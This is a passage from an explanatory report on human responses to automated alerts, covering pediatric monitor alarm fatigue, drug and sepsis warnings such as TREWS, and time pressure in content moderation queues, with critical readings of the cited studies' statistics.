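| Breathing rate | 48% | 1% | 81% | 14% |
| All clinical alarms | 39% | 1% | 76% | 13% |

Heart-rate alarms on the ward were usually accurate, but none of the 266 needed any action. Blood oxygen alarms were far more useful in intensive care than on the ward. The intensive care patients had heart or lung failure, so real emergencies were more common. These patients probably also moved less and disturbed their sensors less often.

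### The 2017 video study

For the second study, Bonafide's team filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children on one general ward between July 2014 and November 2015. The 551 hours of video included 11,745 alarms, 50 of them actionable, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). That is about one alarm every three minutes for each child, and one actionable alarm about every 11 hours. A nurse with three children would face 64 alarms an hour. Checking each for a minute would take more than an hour, so nurses had to ignore or postpone some.

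*Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The team put small cameras in each child's room and at the central station, where a screen showed readings from all the monitors but nobody was assigned to watch it. A research coordinator then watched the video for each alarm on a time-stamped list and judged whether the alarm was valid and actionable. Bonafide checked the valid alarms.

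To test these judgments, the two reviewers separately assessed 883 clinical alarms and agreed on whether 99.7% of them were actionable. High agreement was likely because almost all of the alarms were nonactionable. The reviewers disagreed on about three alarms, and if 1% were actionable, as on the ward in the first study, there were only about nine actionable alarms in the set.

*How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports on responses to alarms that sounded while the nurse was out of the room. Response time ran from the start of the alarm until a member of the clinical staff entered the room or looked at the central station. The adjusted median was 10.4 minutes, but the average for actionable alarms was under one minute. The hospital also gives an overall average of seven minutes, which probably differs from the 10.4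 minutes because the latter comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other factors.

Entering the room counted as a response even if the person had not come because of the alarm. If a nurse ignored an alarm from a loose sensor and came in 20 minutes later with medicine, that counted as a 20-minute response. The overall figure therefore partly measures how often staff visit a child anyway.

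### What made nurses faster or slower

Healio gives these adjusted response times:

| Faster | Minutes | Slower | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse with one patient | 3.5 | Nurse with more than two | 10.6 |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse with a year or more | 8.8 |
| Child under the complex care service | 5.3 | Other children | 11.1 |
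| Child whose earlier alarm had needed action | 5.5 | Child with no such alarm | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

Nurses responded faster when the alarm or the child's history suggested greater danger, as they would if they were sorting alarms well. The staffing effect is less reassuring, because a nurse with three patients, unlike a nurse with one, may know that an alarm deserves a look and still be unable to leave the others.

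When family members were in the room, nurses may have assumed that a parent would call if something were wrong. That is reasonable if the child is visibly struggling, but a parent may not recognise a problem that shows only on the monitor.

Responses also became a little slower with each hour of the shift. Nurses may have been getting tired, or they may have learned over the day which child's sensor kept slipping. Years of alarms may also explain the difference between new and experienced nurses, either by dulling the experienced nurses' responses or by teaching them which alarms were harmless. Comparing the two groups on actionable alarms alone would help to decide between these explanations, but 50 alarms are too few for that.

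### Two results on alarm fatigue

In the 2015 study, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours, with half of the children in intensive care and half on a general ward. They recorded 5,070 alarms and measured response times to the potentially critical ones that sounded with no clinician in the room. Responses were slower when the same child had had more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

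| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

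In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long. On the ward, even after 80 nonactionable alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms about as quickly as before, but the slowest tenth of responses took more than an hour. The study's statistical model, which uses all the response times, estimated the ward response time at 7.7 minutes in the quietest group and 15.6 minutes in the noisiest.

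The noisiest groups contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. The researchers chose the cut-off of 80 to represent the top 5% of patients, which would be about two of the 40 children. One long absence by a nurse can produce many slow responses, because the next visit answers every alarm that sounded in the meantime. Late visits may also cause nonactionable alarms, rather than result from them, because a loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until someone fixes it.

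The 2017 study used the same two-hour measure and found no effect on response time. It had more than twice as much video, and it could adjust for staffing and other factors, which the first study was too small to do. If children with noisy monitors tended to have busier nurses, for example, the first study would have shown slower responses even without any alarm fatigue.

The studies also differed in how they selected nurses and what they counted as a response. In the first, the researchers began by approaching nurses whose patients had the highest alarm rates, so they saw more extreme cases. They counted a response only when the nurse entered the room or looked in through a window or door. In the second, a glance at the central station also counted, and any clinical staff member could respond. A nurse who was tired of alarms and checked the screen instead of walking to the room would have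 seemed slower to respond in the first study than in the second.

The larger study is better evidence on whether hearing many alarms over two hours slows nurses down, and it suggests that the effect is small or absent on a general ward. It is weak evidence about intensive care, which it did not include, and about fatigue that builds up over years. All but the newest nurses had already heard many thousands of alarms, so a two-hour count could not separate those with long-term fatigue from those without it.

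### Slow on average, fast when it matters

The average response time depends almost entirely on the alarms that needed no action. If every alarm had a recorded response, and nurses had taken an hour instead of a minute to respond to each of the 50 actionable ones, the average across all 11,745 would have risen by only 15 seconds. The ten-minute median therefore can't be used to judge how well nurses sorted actionable alarms from the rest.

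Bonafide told HealthDay (2017) that the nurses were generally very good at predicting which alarms would matter, and that no slow response had endangered a child. The nurses already knew a good deal about each case, like the air traffic controllers who had often dealt with a conflict before the alert.

Differences in sound also help nurses sort alarms. Marjorie Funk, a professor of nursing at Yale, told HealthDay that alarms for serious events sound different and that nurses respond to them immediately. In the 2015 study, nurses responded to alarms for lethal rhythms in 1.2 minutes, though all five were false. The cry-wolf effect would make nurses slow to answer these alarms, so their quick response makes more sense as a judgment about consequences, since missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than checking on a patient unnecessarily.

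However, the one-minute figure probably makes the nurses look better than they were, because a quick response could itself cause an alarm to be counted as actionable. Suppose a child's oxygen dips for 90 seconds. If a nurse arrives after 40 seconds and clears the child's airway, the alarm counts as actionable and the response as fast. If nobody comes and the child recovers, the reviewers may well decide that the dip didn't need treatment.

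The 2017 definition also left out alarms that bedside staff had misinterpreted, which could be actionable in the first study. In the 2017 study, an untreated alarm could count as actionable only if no clinician had witnessed it. If a nurse looked at the screen, wrongly decided that the child was fine and consulted nobody, the alarm counted as nonactionable. The study can therefore show how soon someone looked, but not how often that person made the right decision.

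Fifty alarms would be a small sample even with a perfect definition. If none had a dangerous delay, the true share could still be as high as 6%. The average could also hide a serious delay, because 49 responses of 30 seconds and one of 25 minutes average about a minute.

Deaths are rarer still. If ignored alarms led to one child's death per 100,000 hours of monitoring, the chance of seeing one in 551 hours would be about one in 180. The cameras may also have improved behaviour. Four of the 36 nurses in the first study said they had responded faster because they knew the researchers were filming them.

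The main evidence on rare disasters comes from accident reports. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in the serious alarm-related events reported to it. These reports show that ignoring an alarm can cause great harm. But they leave out the alarms that nurses were right to ignore, so they cannot show how well nurses tell which alarms matter.

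Studies in other units support the idea that nurses sort alarms and also tire of them to some extent. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed nurses in a Dutch neonatal unit. The nurses responded to only a fraction of the critical alarms. They responded faster when the infant was unstable and more slowly when the infant had a chronic illness.

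*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm milder ones. Both times rose slightly in noisier hours. The busiest time of day had about 250 more technical alarms an hour than the quietest, which at the estimated rates would add about two seconds to the response to a severe alarm and 52 seconds to a milder one. Busy hours also bring more patients, so the alarms may not be the cause of the delay. Staff had to confirm severe alarms by hand at the bedside, while milder ones fell silent if the readings returned to normal, so staff had less reason to hurry to the milder ones.

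### Programmes that reduce alarms

The 2015 figures suggest which alarms hospitals could reduce. Heart-rate alarms and alarms for less serious rhythm problems made up 36% of clinical alarms on the ward, and none of those 510 alarms was actionable. The true proportion of actionable alarms in this group could still be as high as one in 170, so switching them off would be risky. Widening the limits that trigger them is a milder step. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review of work in intensive care, cites an American study in which adjusting the heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% removed 43% of nonactionable alarms without compromising safety.

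*Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger reduction at Stanford's children's hospital using conditional alarm logic, which makes the monitor check further conditions before it sounds. According to a summary by Philips (2026), which sells patient monitors, the median number of alarms per patient day fell by 75% in paediatric intensive care and by 82% in another unit. Two years later the reduction was still 74%, and cases of children needing more intensive care had not increased. In a 2020 study at another children's hospital, also summarised by Philips (2026), notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed day. Emergency team calls and transfers to intensive care did not change, and nurses were more satisfied and reported faster responses.

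These results make it unlikely that the hospitals silenced many important alarms. They do not show that nurses now catch more emergencies, because we would also expect the number of transfers to stay steady if the removed alarms had never affected care. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026), a review of hospital technology, warns that fewer alarms are no gain if important signals arrive late or nurses have to compensate by watching patients more closely themselves.

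At Bonafide's hospital, response to alarms improved by 59% and notifications fell by 21%, from 27.4 to 21.6 per occupied bed day, after a programme that ran from 2018 to 2023. These figures come from *Pediatric Patient Safety Learning Laboratory to Reengineer Continuous Physiologic Monitoring Systems*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government agency that funded the work. The hospital also gave nurses new smartphones for alarm messages, trained staff and changed its policies. A drop of about six notifications per bed a day seems too small to explain such a large improvement, so the phones and training may have mattered more.

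To study emergency responses without waiting for real emergencies, the team also sent nurses 59 simulated alarms for dangerously low oxygen that appeared to come from actual patients. Airport software similarly inserts fake weapons into images of real bags. PSNet's *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations* (2023) lists backup notifications and teamwork among the factors that led to a successful response. A colleague could go to the child when the assigned nurse was busy or had not noticed the alarm.

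## Drug and sepsis warnings shown to doctors

Hospital software checks each drug a doctor orders against the patient's record. If it finds a problem, such as a recorded allergy, an unusually high dose or a second drug that reacts badly with the first, it may show a pop-up warning that the doctor must close before continuing. Doctors accept a warning by cancelling or changing the order, and override it by going ahead. Some doctors accept a warning and then order the same drug again, so *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* also counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

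A drug warning appears after the doctor has chosen the drug, so a doctor who overrides it is keeping that choice, often with one click. A sepsis warning concerns an illness the doctor may not have considered yet, and the doctor has hours to respond.

### A few seconds per pop-up

In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) measured how long the 75 most common pop-up alerts stayed open at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. These alerts appeared 1.2 million times in 17 months. Doctors and other prescribers closed 67% of the inpatient alerts and 39% of the outpatient ones in under three seconds.

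Only about 4% of these pop-ups were safety warnings. Many of the rest asked for missing data such as the patient's weight, and one reminded staff to offer sunglasses to people with dilated pupils. The study left out warnings about interacting or duplicate drugs because it could not time them accurately. The three-second figures therefore mainly show how fast people dismiss routine reminders.

Safety warnings stayed open for a median of about five seconds. One, for patients with both an epidural and a blood thinner, was 26 words long, which takes six and a half seconds to read at four words a second. A doctor who has seen it before may recognise it much sooner, so closing it quickly does not prove that the doctor failed to understand it.

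Pop-ups that required a typed reply or a choice from a menu stayed open for six to seven seconds. Elias and colleagues recommend such extra steps for critical warnings, but some of the added time is spent typing. The effect of novelty also fades. A new pop-up about high blood pressure, which asked the doctor to choose a response, stayed open for a median of ten seconds in its first two months and six seconds after that.

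The typical prescriber saw only 12 of these pop-ups a month and spent less than a minute on them in total. Elias and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue probably comes more from the interruptions than from the time they take. The load was uneven, with the 5% of prescribers who saw the most pop-ups receiving 41% of them, or about 169 a month each.

In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues asked 127 students to order 60 drugs on a hospital system, with warnings on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders. All the students then saw the same ten warnings. Those who had seen the fewest warnings before spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each, while the others spent 10 to 11 seconds. All three groups responded correctly to between 86% and 91% of the warnings, and the time students spent on a warning did not predict whether they responded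 correctly.

The students made more mistakes when they should have cancelled an order than when they should have overridden the warning. They were told to work quickly and got no feedback, so they may have learned that overriding was the fastest way to finish. They also knew little medicine, so a doctor might benefit more from the extra five seconds.

The timing of a warning may matter as much as how long it stays open. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, a small study on English hospital wards, found that prescribers were less likely to override warnings about preventing blood clots when they saw them outside ward rounds than during them. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's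 record for another reason.

### How often the overrides were right

AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a three-year study by Nanji and colleagues at one American teaching hospital. Prescribers there overrode 73.3% of warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers considered about 60% of all the overrides appropriate, but the figure depended heavily on the type of warning:

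| Type of warning | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Drug not on the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Different drug advised because of age | 26.4% |
| Different drug advised because of kidney function | 2.2% |

The hospital was using an older system it had built itself. Elsewhere, results for kidney warnings vary widely. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* found that 12% of kidney-related overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* put the share at 29.4%. Most of these appropriate overrides involved a kidney reading that had only temporarily dipped below a drug's limit.

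By contrast, most overrides of kidney warnings on a commercial system in Boston intensive care units were appropriate. Half of them concerned potassium and other electrolytes, which the hospital's earlier system had not issued warnings about. A high override rate for "kidney warnings" can therefore be worrying at one hospital but reasonable at another.

### How reviewers decide what is appropriate

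Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, studied warnings about high doses in the same Boston units. Prescribers overrode 93% of 1,525 warnings. Specialists had written criteria for each kind of warning, based on guidelines and their own experience. A pharmacist and a research assistant independently checked every override against these criteria, discussed disagreements and called in a third reviewer when necessary. They judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate.

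Before any discussion, the two reviewers agreed on 88% of the 1,418 overrides. They disagreed on about 170, which is more than the 159 they eventually classed as inappropriate. Some of these disagreements may have been about which criterion applied, but the final count depends a good deal on how the reviewers settled doubtful cases.

An appropriate override is also weak evidence that a doctor was careful. A doctor who dismissed all 1,525 warnings unread would have been right between 83% and 90% of the time, depending on how many of the accepted warnings were correct. The share of unsuitable orders that prescribers stopped is more informative, and it was at most 40%. They accepted 107 warnings, and if all of those were correct, they stopped 107 of 266 unsuitable orders.

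### Harm after an override

When doctors overrode an alert but should have changed the order, patients received the drug in only 20 of 159 cases (13%), compared with 63% of cases in which the override was appropriate. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other doctors caught many of the errors later.

Among patients who did receive the drug, the study found 5.0 harmful events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. The higher rate comes from one patient out of 20. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four, although the published analysis reports it as highly significant.

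Wong and colleagues cite earlier work with more data on other kinds of warning. It covered 2,448 overrides of allergy, interaction, kidney, age and dose warnings in the same units. Possible or definite harm followed 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of the appropriate ones, again among patients who received the drug. The difference remained after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness.

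But 52 of the 56 harmful events were only possibly due to the drug. Of the 56, 36 were abnormal readings of the QT interval, a measure of how long the heart takes to reset between beats. Reviewers had considered the patient's earlier QT interval when judging whether the override was appropriate. So patients already close to the danger limit were probably more likely both to have an override classed as inappropriate and to cross the limit whatever the doctor prescribed.

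In the most serious case, a patient arrived with a QT interval already above the limit, and a doctor overrode a warning about adding another drug that could lengthen it. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers concluded only that the override might have contributed.

### Removing warnings that doctors rightly ignore

If doctors rightly override a type of warning nearly every time, the hospital can consider switching it off. About 30% of the overridden dose warnings concerned continuous infusions, and 426 of those 429 overrides were appropriate because the order followed the hospital's guidelines. Without these warnings, the share of overrides that were inappropriate would rise from 11% to 16%, so doctors would have slightly more reason to read the remaining warnings. But doctors would also no longer see the three infusion warnings they should have heeded,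 or any that they accepted.

Removing whole categories of warnings is riskier, because overrides can be appropriate in general but less often so in serious cases. In Nanji and colleagues' results, 96.5% of allergy-warning overrides were appropriate, but in the Boston units the figure was only 69% for allergies recorded as potentially life-threatening. Many of the unnecessary allergy warnings were for paracetamol (acetaminophen), because the record listed an allergy to a pill that combined it with another drug such as oxycodone. Correcting those records would remove these false alerts without losing the true ones.

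Hospitals can also set two dose limits, one that triggers a warning and a higher one that blocks the prescription. Wong and colleagues describe a hospital where two doctors proposed such limits for its 100 most commonly prescribed drugs, and researchers compared the limits with a year of prescriptions. A dose with an accidental extra zero would often exceed the higher limit, so the software could stop it without relying on a doctor to read a pop-up.

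Filtering has to be maintained. When the Boston hospital replaced its own system with a commercial one, it lost years of adjustments and the number of warnings rose about fivefold. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found no harm in 43 cases where doctors had overridden a warning never to combine two drugs. With so few cases, the true rate of harm could be as high as 7%.

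There is much stronger evidence that filtering reduces the number of warnings than that it protects patients. According to AHRQ PSNet, drug warnings in general have yet to improve clinical outcomes, and in a review cited by Baysari and colleagues, only about half of studies showed any benefit to prescribing. It would be hard to test at a single hospital whether better filtering reduces patient harm. In the dose study, one harmful event followed an inappropriate override in eight months, so even a filter that prevented every such event would take years to show a clear effect.

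### A sepsis alert that asks for a diagnosis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, and American standards set a three-hour window for treatment. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from test results, vital signs, notes and medical history. Before TREWS, one hospital used a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

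TREWS shows an alert as an icon in the doctor's patient list, without interrupting the doctor. Clicking the icon shows which factors triggered the alert, the estimated risk and which sepsis treatments the patient has had. The doctor then records whether the patient has sepsis. A nurse can look at the alert first and pass it on if there are signs of a new or worsening infection.

Researchers followed the system at five hospitals for up to two years:

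| Group | Patient visits |
|---|---|
| All visits screened | 469,419 |
| Sepsis, according to a later check of the records | 9,805 |
| Flagged by TREWS | 31,591 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 8,033 (82% of sepsis cases) |
| Flagged and evaluated by a doctor or other senior clinician | 28,243 (89% of flagged) |
| Evaluated and confirmed as sepsis | 10,644 (38% of evaluated) |
| Confirmed, with sepsis | 5,388 |

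Clinicians confirmed 71% of the sepsis cases they evaluated and about 25% of the cases that the later check did not class as sepsis. If a confirmation counts as detecting sepsis, d' is about 1.2, so the clinicians could tell the two groups apart but made many errors of both kinds.

The later check relied partly on doctors' orders for suspected infection, so a doctor who confirmed an alert and ordered tests made the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case. This makes the clinicians look more accurate than they were. On the other hand, some patients may have developed sepsis only after a doctor had correctly dismissed the alert, which would make the clinicians look less accurate.

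Clinicians evaluated 73% of alerts within three hours. They were less likely to do so when their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. They wrongly dismissed more sepsis cases in the evening and at night, and when the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways.

### Did confirming the alert save lives?

A larger analysis covered 590,736 patients at the same hospitals. It focused on 6,877 sepsis patients whom the alert had identified before they received antibiotics, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18.7% lower risk of dying in hospital than the others, after adjustment for the severity and presentation of their illness. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this a trial,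 but nobody randomly assigned patients to prompt confirmation.

The same result could occur even if the alert had no effect. On a crowded night, a doctor may be late both in opening the alert and in examining the patient, and the delay in treatment would harm the patient. In an obvious case, a doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert quickly, and may have treated the patient just as quickly without it.

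Suppose that half of the patients have clear symptoms and a 12% risk of death, and the other half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Doctors confirm 80% of the clear cases in time and 40% of the confusing ones, but confirmation has no effect on the risk of death. About 14.7% of the confirmed patients then die, compared with 18% of the rest, a relative reduction of 19%. The researchers' adjustments would remove some of this difference, but only to the extent that patients' records captured what made their cases confusing.

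The estimate for treatment times has the same problem. Prompt confirmation was associated with antibiotic orders 1.85 hours sooner, but the comparison group included patients whose doctors had decided they did not have sepsis and so had no reason to order antibiotics for it. When the researchers compared patients with any prompt evaluation, including a dismissal, to those without one, the difference was 1.12 hours.

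Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers were also entitled to income from TREWS. The system may still work, and a faster start to antibiotics is a plausible way for it to save lives. But the 18.7% could be partly or even mainly due to differences between patients.

### Trials of sepsis alerts

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two. In one, with 598 sepsis patients in an American-style emergency department, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, up from 22.5. The pharmacist may explain much of the improvement, since a second person was now responsible for getting the drug to the patient.

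The second trial, at a hospital in Thailand, compared 256 sepsis patients treated with a machine-learning alert and 318 treated without it. With the alert, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it, but the median time was only four minutes shorter, at 46 minutes instead of 50. Staff were already giving antibiotics quickly, so the alert could save little time. In the same review, the only evidence of an effect on deaths came from the two studies that were not randomised.

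A much larger trial did find fewer deaths. Arabi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, randomised the order in which 45 wards in Saudi Arabia switched on a sepsis alert. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. This is better evidence than the TREWS result that an alert can save lives. The trial tested the alert together with everything staff did in response, so it does not show how well doctors judged individual alerts.

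Recent evidence from ordinary practice is similar but less certain. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies that associated alert systems with a 19% lower risk of death. *Digital innovation in healthcare* followed 718,000 patients at four English hospital groups. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after sepsis screening began, but after the researchers allowed for existing trends, the fall was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced screening.

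Many studies do not measure outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies measured more than the alert's accuracy. Accuracy can be misleading because an alert that recognises sepsis from the doctor's own tests for it adds little to what the doctor already suspects. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the accuracy of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

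### Why doctors answer one alert and dismiss the other

| | High-dose drug warning, Boston | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor must decide | Whether to keep an order they have just made | Whether the patient has sepsis |
| What it shows | A dose above the recommended limit | Reasons for the alert, estimated risk, treatment so far |
| Time to respond | Seconds, while the order waits | About three hours |
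| If the doctor does nothing | The order does not go through | The alert stays unanswered |
| How often it is right | At most 17% | About 25% |
| What doctors did | Accepted 7% | Evaluated 89%, confirmed 34% of all alerts |

TREWS alerts were right somewhat more often, but this alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference in how doctors responded. Evaluating an alert is also easier than changing a prescription, since dismissing the alert counts as evaluating it. It is fairer to compare the 7% of dose warnings that doctors accepted with the 34% of sepsis alerts that they confirmed.

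Timing may explain part of the remaining gap between drug warnings and sepsis alerts. A drug warning appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, but a doctor who opens a sepsis alert may not have decided yet whether the patient has sepsis. In the experiments on machine advice, people under time pressure seemed to keep whatever answer they already had. No study has tested this explanation by showing doctors the same warning before and after they choose a drug.

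Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic sepsis model in 2023, even though sepsis is serious. Doctors in the Boston intensive care units overrode 92% of drug interaction warnings but only about 2% of warnings that a drug was unsuitable for an older patient. The researchers thought the age warnings might have succeeded because they were the most specific to the patient.

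## Decisions in content moderation queues

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. They often have only the post itself to go on and a quota that allows about 20 seconds to judge it, whereas a doctor who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient.

### From upload to appeal

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a typical path for a post, based on discussions with six companies including Meta. Software first compares the upload with a database of known banned material and blocks any match. Other posts usually go live within seconds. A classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, may then flag the post, or a user may report it. The classifier can remove the post without human review if its estimate is high enough. TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating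 content this way, according to Global Dating Insights.

The remaining cases wait for a moderator. Meta ranks its queue by how likely a post is to break the rules, how fast people are sharing it and how severe the harm could be. The order matters because a post often stays up while it waits, even when moderators fall behind, though the platform may show it to fewer people.

A moderator can remove a post, leave it up or, on some platforms, make it less visible. Moderators can pass difficult cases to a more experienced colleague, and some platforms have specialist teams for particular harms. An author whose post is removed can usually appeal, and this may be their first chance to explain what the post meant.

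The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to publish some data on how quickly they act. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* lists median response times to orders from authorities and the time taken to act on reports of illegal material. These figures combine time in the queue with time in front of a moderator, so a moderator may have spent only 20 seconds on a post that took 20 hours to process.

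### About 19 seconds per post

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. The moderators routinely had around 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That is 19 seconds per item, or 17 with an hour's break. Platforms also expected at least 95% accuracy, which allows 75 errors a shift. This workload may be unusually heavy. Blackwell writes in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) that a typical outsourced moderator reviews hundreds of items a day, and 500 a day would allow 58 seconds each.

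In *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), an article about the study, the same researchers describe watching over a shared screen as moderators worked. One, who moderated audio for an Indian platform, said she "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time". De-ranking, which makes a post less visible, took four steps, while removing a post took two. She skipped items flagged for de-ranking, so impersonations, for example, often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators removed posts instead of de-ranking them, so the extra steps could lead to wrongful removals as well as misses.

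Another moderator's supervisor had told her to remove every highlighted word from a profile, and the researchers saw her do so without considering the context. The software also often showed a post without the conversation around it. A lower quota would give moderators time to think about a highlighted insult, but without that conversation they might still be unable to tell whether it was a joke between friends.

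Over time, moderators reduced the long guidelines to a short list of clear violations they could remember. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the resulting decisions as "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven", meaning moderators settled for an answer that seemed reasonable.

The interviews and shared screens are good evidence that moderators take these shortcuts and of why they do. They cannot establish an error rate, which would require independently checking a sample of decisions, or show how much better the moderators would do with a lower quota. The sixteen participants were not a random sample, and moderators unhappy with their quotas may have been more willing to take part. But moderators outside this group face similar pressure. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on 38 interviews in India with moderators, contractors, trade unions and others, also describes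 targets for quantity and quality and decisions made within seconds.

### Which posts take longer

Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, asked 1,854 American adults to compare pairs of invented posts. For each pair, they chose the post more likely to break a hate speech policy taken from X. They had no deadline and took a median of 11.2 seconds. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, they took about 4.5 seconds longer than when the posts differed in this respect. (The published counts do not quite match, since 15 pairs per person would make 27,810 pairs and the analysis covers 29,664, but this is unlikely to explain such a clear difference.)

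People decided fastest when one post contained a racist or homophobic slur and the other was innocuous. They were slowest when neither post contained an offensive term or both used anti-white language. Without an obvious difference in wording, they probably had to weigh the topic, the author and the tone.

The experiment measured time, not accuracy, and moderators usually judge one post at a time, so it cannot show how many errors a 19-second limit causes. But it suggests that a uniform limit gives moderators more time than they need for easy posts and too little for hard ones. Given the speed-accuracy tradeoff, they would then make most of the extra errors on hard posts.

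A quota for a whole shift is less rigid, because moderators can save time on easy posts. Suppose an easy post takes 12 seconds and the quota is 1,500 posts in eight hours:

| Share of hard posts in the queue | Time available for each hard post |
|---|---|
| 10% | 84 seconds |
| 20% | 48 seconds |
| 50% | 26 seconds |

Automation tends to increase the share of hard posts in the queue by removing the clear cases. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the German internet research institute HIIG, notes that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026 and that the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff. A quota that was reasonable for the old mix of posts may be much too strict for the posts that remain.

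Davidson also gave the pairs to three AI models that reason in text before answering. The models wrote more about the pairs that took people longer, and he suggests that long reasoning could flag a case for human review. A platform could also use this signal to give the moderator more time.

### Published error rates

The DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated systems, which does not tell us how often moderators are wrong. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from the first standardised reports, covering the second half of 2025. These are five of the eight platforms:

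| Platform | Accuracy | Precision (share of removals that were correct) | Recall (share of violations caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube, user posts | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Recall is the share of violations that the automated system catches. Facebook can report 100% accuracy while missing nearly half of violations if the vast majority of posts are harmless. YouTube's recall was 0.15% for user posts and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so wide that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

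Outsiders also cannot reliably tell from the public records which decisions humans made. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no individual decision as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it had supposedly made them on the day the content appeared.

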